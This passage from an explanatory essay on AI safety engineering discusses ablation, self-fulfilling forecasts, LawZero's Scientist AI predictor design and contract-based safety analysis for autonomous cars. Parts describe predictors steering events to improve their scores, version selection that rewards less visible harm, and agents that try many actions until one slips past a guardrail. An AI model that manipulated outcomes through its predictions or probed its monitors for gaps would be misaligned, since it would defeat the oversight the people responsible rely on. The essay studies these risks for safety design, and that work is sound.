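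Geneticists often remove a gene and see no effect. *Robustness and Specificity in Signal Transduction via Physiologic Protein Interaction Networks* reports that researchers could disable any one of about 80% of yeast genes without affecting survival or growth in several environments. Other researchers tried a vast range of chemicals and stresses and found that nearly every gene was necessary for the best growth in at least one condition. *Dedicated transcriptomics combined with power analysis lead to functional understanding of genes* quotes the question "But did you take it to the opera?", which the biologist Lewis Wolpert routinely asked colleagues who reported that a mouse was normal without some gene.

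Other genes may also compensate for the missing one. *Genetic compensation* explains that mice without the gene *Rpl22* make proteins normally because a related gene becomes more active. Removing two genes together can reveal an effect that removing either alone does not. *Reverse-genetics studies of lncRNAs* reports that mice can survive without *Cdk2* or without *Cdk4*, two genes that help control cell division, but die as embryos without both. Researchers who ablate parts of AI agents can likewise try more tasks and remove parts in combination.

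### What engineers can do that evolution can't

Natural selection can't favor a good heart separately from the animal that has it. If an animal with an excellent heart dies before it reproduces because its lungs are weak, it leaves no offspring to inherit the heart. An engineer, by contrast, can take the world model out of a failed agent, freeze it so that further training doesn't change it, and install a copy in another agent. The engineer can also train a world model on its own prediction errors before any agent exists.

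The analogy with evolution gives only limited support to the argument that only the whole agent's success should count. Natural selection rewards only reproduction, but engineers usually have a signal besides the whole agent's success, and it is often easier to obtain and more precise. They still need end-to-end tests to find out whether an agent works, but that need doesn't depend on the analogy.

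A gene's success in evolution depends on its average effect across many bodies, because sexual reproduction puts copies of it into bodies with different combinations of other genes. This average resembles a Shapley value, except that common combinations count for more. Yudkowsky makes the related point that a gene's contribution depends on the other genes that are common in the population as well as on the outside world. Similarly, if many developers download a world model, try it in different agents and keep using it only where it helps, it will spread because of its average usefulness. That average is a better guide to how the model will do in a new agent than its success in any single agent.

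A component copied into a new agent keeps its internal workings, but its accuracy in use and its contribution to the agent may change. One reason is that the new agent may reach different situations. For example, the text-based model of science experiments trained on GPT-4o's recordings worked much less well for GPT-4o-mini. A transplanted heart also depends on its new body, but a world model has the further problem that the new agent can reach situations where the model's predictions are wrong.

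Engineers can also change several parts at once. Yudkowsky explains that evolution has no foresight, so it builds something complex only if each step brings an immediate advantage. If an eye needed five separate genes and each were present in 20% of a population, only one animal in 3,125 would have all five. Complex organs therefore evolve in steps, with each new gene spreading because it is useful alongside genes that are already common.

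The agent with the mountain road shows the effect of this limitation. Installing a perfect predictor alone made it less successful, and removing the planner's discount alone would have done the same, but the two changes together made it more successful. A process that made one change at a time and kept only immediate improvements would never have found the better agent. Evolution is limited in this way, but an engineer can make both changes at once, and so doesn't have to reject a component because it doesn't help the present agent.

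### Learning within a lifetime

The contrast between engineering and evolution is less sharp for brains. Natural selection acted on whole animals, but it produced brains that can learn directly from some of their own prediction errors. A rat that expects food behind a door and finds none can change its expectation immediately.

Philosophers have adjusted the selected-effect account to cover such learning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a version by Justin Garson in which a trait can acquire a function if the body retains it over others during a single lifetime. On this view, a learned expectation can have a function that no ancestor's expectation had.

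Human knowledge is poor evidence that training an agent only for success will produce an accurate world model, because people owe much of what they know to learning from errors, not just to selection for reproduction. Berke and colleagues' simulations of evolving perception are a cleaner test of selection alone, since their agents could not change how they perceived the world during their lives. That also makes the simulations weaker evidence about beliefs that an agent can correct through experience.

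Some artificial agents are closer to the evolutionary case than modular agents are. If engineers train a single network only on task success, no part of it receives a separate signal for accurate prediction, and the engineers may not find a world model they can freeze or move. They are then in much the same position as a biologist studying an unfamiliar animal, except that they can copy the whole network, restart it from the same state and record every number inside it. Jonas and Kording had the same access to their processor, but disabling its transistors one by one didn't reveal how it worked.

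## Can safety rest on testing the truth-tracking part by itself?

Engineers who can train a predictor separately from an agent have a safety reason to do so. A prediction can change what happens once people act on it. If training then rewards the predictor for how events turned out, the predictor may learn to steer events instead of forecasting them. Some researchers therefore want to train predictors, and choose between them, only by accuracy on data that the predictions could not have influenced. This removes one source of danger, but it doesn't show that a system containing the predictor is safe.

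### A forecast that makes itself true

Suppose a predictor publishes its estimate of the probability that a bank will fail. If the forecast is below 0.5, depositors stay calm and the bank fails with probability 0.10. If it is 0.5 or higher, they rush to withdraw their money and the bank fails with probability 0.95. Two versions of the predictor publish different forecasts.

| Version | Published forecast | Failures per 100 banks | Expected Brier score | Expected log score |
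|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 10 | 0.090 | 0.325 |
| B | 0.95 | 95 | 0.048 | 0.199 |

Both versions are perfectly calibrated, but Version B has better scores because it is easier to predict whether a bank will fail after a panic. An engineer who released both and kept the one with the smaller errors would keep Version B, resulting in 85 more failures per 100 banks, even if nobody had given the predictor a goal of ruining banks.

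An open-loop test on old records can't create this preference. The banks in those records failed or survived before the predictor existed, so the predictor can improve its score only by matching what happened.

### The Scientist AI

The Scientist AI is a design meant to keep this incentive out of training. It comes from LawZero, a nonprofit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded in 2025. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes its two main components. The estimator gives the probability that a statement such as "this drug will treat the disease" is true. The generator proposes hypotheses and explanations for the estimator to assess. For a mathematical conjecture, the generator might sketch a proof, and the estimator would judge each step.

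Only the estimator has to be neutral. The generator may produce misleading or self-serving arguments, because its proposals take effect only if the estimator approves them. Fornasiere and colleagues compare this to proof systems in which a limited but trustworthy checker uses a powerful, untrusted prover.

The training data also differ from those of an ordinary language model. People write to persuade, sell and entertain, and much of what they write is false. LawZero's method, called contextualization, attributes each claim to its source. "The Earth is flat" becomes a record that a certain person wrote it at a certain time, which is true even though the claim is false. Only direct measurements, the output of executed code and proven results enter the data as facts. The estimator has to infer whether any other claim is true.

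For example, suppose the estimator gives a probability of 0.5 to a bridge being closed. A local newspaper then reports a closure, as it would 90% of the time if the bridge were closed and 30% of the time if it were open. By Bayes' rule, the probability rises to

$$\frac{0.5\times0.9}{0.5\times0.9+0.5\times0.3}=0.75.$$

If a thousand websites announce that the bridge was closed, but would have done so whether or not it was true, the figure stays at 0.75. An ordinary language model trained on the same text would become more likely to write that the bridge was closed.

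The longer formal paper by Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, lists what this method must achieve but gives no finished algorithm. It also assumes that the estimator will learn to use the factual form correctly in subjects where the data are almost all claims. To encourage this, the generator must include "the claim is true" among the possible explanations whenever somebody makes a claim. Experiments are needed to determine whether that is enough.

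### Training without feedback about consequences

A training process has consequence invariance if it gives a predictor no feedback about the effects of its predictions. This rules out ordinary reinforcement learning from their results. Bengio and colleagues also forbid choosing between saved versions by the errors they make after release, which is how Version B was chosen.

The estimator can still learn to predict consequences. If someone asks what would happen after a bank forecast of 0.95, it should predict a panic. Training may penalise a wrong answer to that question, but must not reward an answer for causing or preventing a panic. Records of what happened after release can be used as ordinary observations in a later training run.

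Bengio and colleagues also give a formal definition. Let $\sigma$ be a relabelling that swaps futures which looked equally likely at the outset, without changing the past. Let $T(Q\to Q')$ be the probability that one training update turns predictor $Q$ into predictor $Q'$. Training is consequence-invariant if, for every such relabelling,

$$T(\sigma Q\to\sigma Q')=T(Q\to Q').$$

If we swap the futures everywhere in the predictor's answers, training must proceed exactly as before, except that the futures are swapped there too. A process that favoured one of those futures would fail this test.

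The main illustration is a marker that moves one step left or right along a line. The predictor's published probability of a move to the right becomes the true probability, as long as it lies between 0.25 and 0.75. A predictor could hold the marker near position 5 by forecasting 0.75 whenever it is to the left of 5 and 0.25 whenever it is to the right. Every forecast would match the true probability. The expected Brier score would be 0.1875, better than the 0.25 of a predictor that always answers 0.5 and lets the marker wander. A predictor that controlled the marker would therefore pass a calibration test.

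A predictor with the invariance property can't do this. Left and right are mirror images, so if it forecasts a move to the right with probability 0.75 at position 3, it must forecast a move to the left with probability 0.75 at position −3, which would push the marker away from 5. The predictor could still hold the marker at position 0, though, because 0 is its own mirror image. Bengio and colleagues require invariance of the training process, not of every predictor it produces, since an imperfect predictor will make some lopsided errors. They add that outside testers would find even this requirement hard to verify.

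### Questions about answers the estimator might not give

An estimator that ignores the effects of its own forecasts will be wrong about the bank. If it accounts for those effects, it might choose whichever forecast makes the future easiest to predict. Fornasiere and colleagues propose to avoid this by asking counterfactual questions during training. The questioner picks a value $q$ and asks how probable an event would be if the estimator answered $q$, regardless of its actual answer. For the bank, the correct reply is 0.10 when $q$ is 0.30 and 0.95 when $q$ is 0.60. The estimator has no influence over $q$, so it gains nothing by preferring one future.

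Separate code, called the scaffold, then looks for a forecast that would still be right after publication. In the notation of Bengio and colleagues, it must satisfy

$$q=Q\bigl(y\mid x,\;do(\text{published forecast}=q)\bigr),$$

where $Q$ is the estimator's answer, $y$ is the event and $x$ is the context. Both 0.10 and 0.95 satisfy this condition for the bank. Sometimes no forecast does. If drivers avoid a road whenever the predicted chance of a traffic jam is at least 0.5, the real chance might be 0.2 after a high forecast and 0.8 after a low one. The scaffold can then publish the forecast with the smallest discrepancy, which is 0.5, with an error of 0.3.

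When several forecasts satisfy the condition, the system needs a rule for choosing among them. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest choosing the one that commits least about the future, while Bengio and colleagues allow the scaffold to prefer the one with the least predicted harm. Suppose that 0.02 and 0.60 would both be correct for another bank. If committing least means staying close to even odds, the first rule selects 0.60 and the second selects 0.02. Publishing 0.02 instead of 0.60 would save 58 of every 100 such banks. The second rule is clearly better for depositors, but it puts a preference about outcomes into the system. Its defenders argue that people can read and audit a rule in the scaffold, unlike a preference hidden in a network.

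Fornasiere and colleagues say that accurately evaluating the counterfactual answers remains an open problem. Only one forecast is published for each bank at each moment, so there is no data on what a different forecast would have caused. Publishing alarming forecasts at random would provide that data, but it would also cause real banks to fail. Bengio and colleagues suggest creating small artificial situations in which forecasts affect outcomes and adding the results to the training data. The estimator would then have to generalise from those situations to real banks.

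The proposal draws on work by Armstrong and O'Rorke (2017) on oracles, AI systems that only answer questions. In one of their designs, the oracle's score counts only when nobody can read its answer. Engineers can measure that score directly, but it covers only cases where the answer stays secret.

### How rare are dangerous predictors?

Removing the feedback doesn't prove that training will never produce a harmful estimator by accident. Bengio and colleagues therefore derive a bound. They call an estimator dangerous if releasing its answers, after screening, would raise the log-odds of a specified harm above a chosen limit, compared with releasing no answers. (The log-odds of a probability $p$ is $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$.) At every stage of training,

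$$P(\text{dangerous})\le C\times R.$$

$R$ is the largest share of dangerous estimators in any group when randomly initialised estimators are grouped by their training loss. $C$ is the largest factor by which training can increase the share of dangerous estimators within a group. If $R$ were one in a million and $C$ were 100, the chance of a dangerous estimator would be at most one in 10,000.

The mathematics is simple if both numbers are small, but nobody can calculate either in practice. Bengio and colleagues argue that $R$ is tiny because serious harm takes many coordinated mistakes. In their example, an estimator screens a mental-health chatbot's messages, and the chatbot can harm 100 users only if the estimator misses the danger in 100 messages to each of them. If 1% of estimators made each mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be $10^{-20000}$.

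They offer this figure only as an illustration, and their theorem doesn't assume independence. But the figure depends heavily on that assumption. If a single flaw, such as a failure to recognise slow manipulation, caused all 10,000 mistakes and occurred in 1% of estimators, 1% of estimators would be dangerous. Consequence invariance means that training doesn't favour such a flaw, but it doesn't make the flaw rare.

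The bound also measures harm by what an ideal reasoner would infer from the training data, so even a perfect estimator may underrate a hazard if the data contain too little information about it. *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (LawZero, 2026) makes the larger claim that accuracy and safety do not trade off. The argument supports this for hidden goals arising inside the estimator. The same statement excludes deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes and larger agents built on the estimator.

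### Results so far

LawZero does not appear to have published results from a trained Scientist AI. In July 2026 it announced that NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and evaluating the core components at scale. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, a magazine article from November 2026, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. An experimental paper on LawZero's research page tests whether existing language models, rather than a Scientist AI, can detect disturbances to their internal activity.

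An independent study does test one property that the Scientist AI's training aims for. The estimator can judge a statement $X$ directly, or average over possible explanations $z$:

$$P(X)=\sum_z P(z)\,P(X\mid z).$$

A model's direct answer about a probability should agree with the answer implied by its other estimates. Suppose a model assigns a 0.75 probability to a news source being careful, and a probability to the source's report being true of 0.9 if the source is careful and 0.5 if it is careless. The overall probability that the report is true is then $0.75\times0.9+0.25\times0.5=0.80$, so a direct answer of 0.70 would be inconsistent.

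In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) asked seven current language models for each of these probabilities in separate conversations. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were the most consistent, with average gaps of 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points. Four of the seven had inconsistencies that persisted when Potash reworded the questions, although GPT-6.1 Sol's were small. Within every model, larger gaps were associated with larger errors, so the gap can help identify unreliable answers when the truth is unknown. But consistent answers could still be wrong. In log-odds, GPT-6.1 Sol's average gap was 0.08, while its average distance from the correct probability was 0.34.

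Some models can therefore come close to this kind of consistency without LawZero's training method. The study provides no evidence about whether that method prevents hidden goals, which is the main reason for using it.

### Choosing versions and freezing the estimator

Developers normally compare versions of a product and keep the one that works best. Doing this with an estimator can bring back the feedback that training excluded. In the bank example, a single choice between two versions was enough, because one of them already made the harmful forecast. Selection needs more rounds to produce an elaborate strategy that no version has yet. Picking the best of 20 versions supplies at most $\log_2 20\approx4.3$ bits of information about which behaviour succeeds, but 50 such rounds, each starting from variants of the last winner, could supply more than 200 bits.

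Engineers who keep retraining until a version passes a safety check are selecting between versions, even if the check is simple. A developer who withdraws every version that causes visible harm may end up with one whose harm is harder to see.

Bengio and colleagues reply that developers should choose versions only by measures calculated from the fixed data. In principle, this removes the feedback loop, but the most accurate version isn't always the most useful. Under LawZero's rule, engineers could not choose between Raeth and Ludwig's two weather models by comparing the costs each leads to. They could still freeze the estimator and use end-to-end results to adjust the planner, the user interface or the threshold for withholding an answer. They could also refuse to release the system if it then fails its test, as long as the result doesn't guide their choice of the next estimator.

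### Harmful planners and the screening of actions

A neutral estimator can serve a harmful planner. If a planner's goal is to poison a water supply, a more accurate estimator helps it choose a method that works. A planner with good aims can also cause harm by misusing correct predictions. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* accepts that the estimator can predict whether an action violates a moral principle without caring about the principle.

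LawZero's defence is a guardrail that uses the estimator to predict the harm its own answers could cause. In one example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The estimator puts the chance at 55%, then estimates a 30% chance that telling the user would lead to serious harm, so the scaffold withholds the answer. The same method could screen the actions of another AI agent. But the guardrail is outside the estimator, so anyone who obtained the estimator alone could run it without the guardrail.

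Even with the guardrail in place, good individual judgements don't guarantee a safe system. Suppose the guardrail withholds any answer that would raise the log-odds of a disaster by 0.1 or more. It would release an answer that raises them by 0.09, which increases a risk of 0.100% to only 0.109%. If the effects of 50 such answers add up, the risk reaches 8.3%, even though every estimate was correct and every decision followed the rule.

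Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this problem. Their argument separately requires the whole sequence of released answers to stay within the limit, even with an ideal estimator. One remedy is to divide a total risk budget among the answers. If the budget is 1 and there are 50 answers, each could add at most 0.02, and the risk would stay below 0.28%. The designers must also know that withholding an answer is safe, which it may not be if a doctor needs the answer in an emergency.

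A standalone test can also overstate how well a guardrail stops an agent that adapts to it. Suppose the guardrail catches 99% of harmful actions in the test. If an agent tries 100 different harmful actions, and each has an independent 1% chance of getting through, there is a 63% chance that at least one will. This is another case of model exploitation, with the guardrail as the model. To claim that screening prevents harm, testers have to run the guardrail with agents that look for its mistakes.

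### Can a passive predictor compete?

Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that systems which choose their own computations and observations will outperform passive predictors, even at prediction. Suppose a machine fails above an unknown temperature setting between 1 and 1,024. A predictor that can choose its tests tries the middle setting, discards half the range, and repeats, finding the limit after ten tests. A passive predictor that receives ten results from random settings is left with about 170 possible settings on average.

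Letting a system choose its computations can help in the same way, because a system that decides which proof to pursue wastes less effort than one that follows a fixed procedure. If Branwen is right, developers who want the best predictions will feel pressure to add agency, and a safe but passive system may lose customers to a less safe one.

Part of this argument doesn't apply to the Scientist AI, because its generator chooses which hypotheses and lines of reasoning the estimator considers. The system therefore keeps control over its own computation, though not over what it observes. If two theories fit the past equally well, it averages over them and doesn't look for an experiment to decide between them. People or the scaffold can order the experiment, and LawZero says it is now working on agents built around the estimator. But the more freedom such an agent has, the more its safety depends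 on the guardrail. Branwen's argument therefore shows only that people might not keep a predictor passive, not that a passive predictor is unsafe.

### From a detector's errors to a vehicle's safety

Standalone results can support a claim about the whole system if engineers have a model of how the parts interact. Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray (2022) show how in *Evaluation Metrics of Object Detection for Quantitative System-Level Analysis of Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*. They start with a confusion matrix, a table of how often a car's object detector gives each answer for each true situation. They combine this table with the car's planner and movements in a Markov chain, a model in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current one. Software then calculates the probability that the car meets a precisely stated requirement, such as always stopping for a pedestrian.

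In a simplified example, a car approaches a crossing, and its detector takes three readings before the last point at which the car can stop.

| True situation | Detector reports a pedestrian | Detector reports nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Empty crossing | 0.05 | 0.95 |

If the planner brakes after a single report, the car fails to stop for a pedestrian only when all three looks miss, which has probability $0.1^3=0.001$. But it also stops at an empty crossing with probability $1-0.95^3\approx0.143$. Both probabilities change if the planner waits for two reports.

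| Planner's rule | Stops for a pedestrian | Stops at an empty crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Brake after one report | 99.9% | 14.3% |
| Brake after two reports | 97.2% | 0.7% |

The same detector leads to 1 failure per 1,000 pedestrians with one planner and 28 with the other. Engineers can calculate this difference before anyone drives the car, though not from the confusion matrix alone.

The calculation assumes that the three looks are independent. Suppose half the misses come from 5% of pedestrians whom the detector never recognises, perhaps because of dark clothing. The confusion matrix stays the same, but with the one-report rule the car fails to stop for about 5% of pedestrians, 50 times as many as before. A tester can discover this by recording whole approaches to a crossing instead of pooling single images.

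Engineers also need a separate matrix for each operating condition that makes a large difference, and an estimate of how often each condition occurs. Suppose the detector recognises 90% of pedestrians by day and 60% at night, and a fifth of approaches are at night. With the one-report rule, the failure rate is 0.1% by day and 6.4% at night, or 1.36% overall. If engineers first averaged the detection rates to 84%, they would calculate a failure rate of only 0.41%.

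Badithela and colleagues make the matrix depend on the distance to the object for a similar reason. They also group the detector's outputs by the distinctions the planner uses. If the car stops for both cyclists and pedestrians, mistaking one for the other shouldn't count against the detector. In their car-pedestrian example, these changes gave less pessimistic estimates of safety than an ordinary confusion matrix.

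### Contracts between parts

Engineers can give each part of a system a contract that states what the part assumes about its inputs and surroundings, and what it guarantees about its output if those assumptions hold. They then check that the guarantees of some parts satisfy the assumptions of others. The contracts for a car that must stop for a pedestrian might look like this.

| Part | Assumes | Guarantees | Chance of failure |
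|---|---|---|---|
| Detector | Daylight, with the pedestrian in view at least 25 m ahead | A report within 0.3 seconds | At most 0.10% |
| Planner | A report from the detector | A command to brake within 0.2 seconds | At most 0.01% |
| Brakes | A command to brake, a dry road and a speed of at most 50 km/h | Deceleration of 7 m/s² | At most 0.01% |

At 50 km/h, the car travels 6.9 m in the half second before it brakes and another 13.8 m while braking, so it stops within 21 m. The total chance of failure is at most $0.10\%+0.01\%+0.01\%=0.12\%$. Adding the limits is valid even if the failures are related, so this calculation doesn't need the independence assumption that caused trouble with the three looks.

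The guarantee no longer holds when an assumption fails. On a wet road where the brakes achieve only 4 m/s², the car needs 31 m to stop. If at least one assumption fails on 2% of approaches, and nobody knows how the car behaves then, the upper limit on the overall failure rate rises from 0.12% to about 2.1%. Improving the detector further would hardly help. Making the car recognise rain or darkness and slow down would be more useful.

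Contracts also help when engineers replace a part. A new version can replace the old one if it works under all the same conditions and guarantees at least as much. The perfect predictor made the mountain-road agent less successful because the agent's planner relied on a predictor that was too optimistic. A written contract would have stated this assumption, and the engineers would have seen that the new predictor violated it.

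A probability estimator can also have a contract. If every prediction is within $\epsilon$ of the true probability, a planner that picks the option with the highest prediction loses at most $2\epsilon$ compared with the best option. Model 1 was off by 0.06 on Routes A and B, so its agent could lose at most 0.12, and it lost 0.10. The error bound must hold for every option the planner might consider. An average error of 0.06 would not be enough, because it still allows model exploitation.
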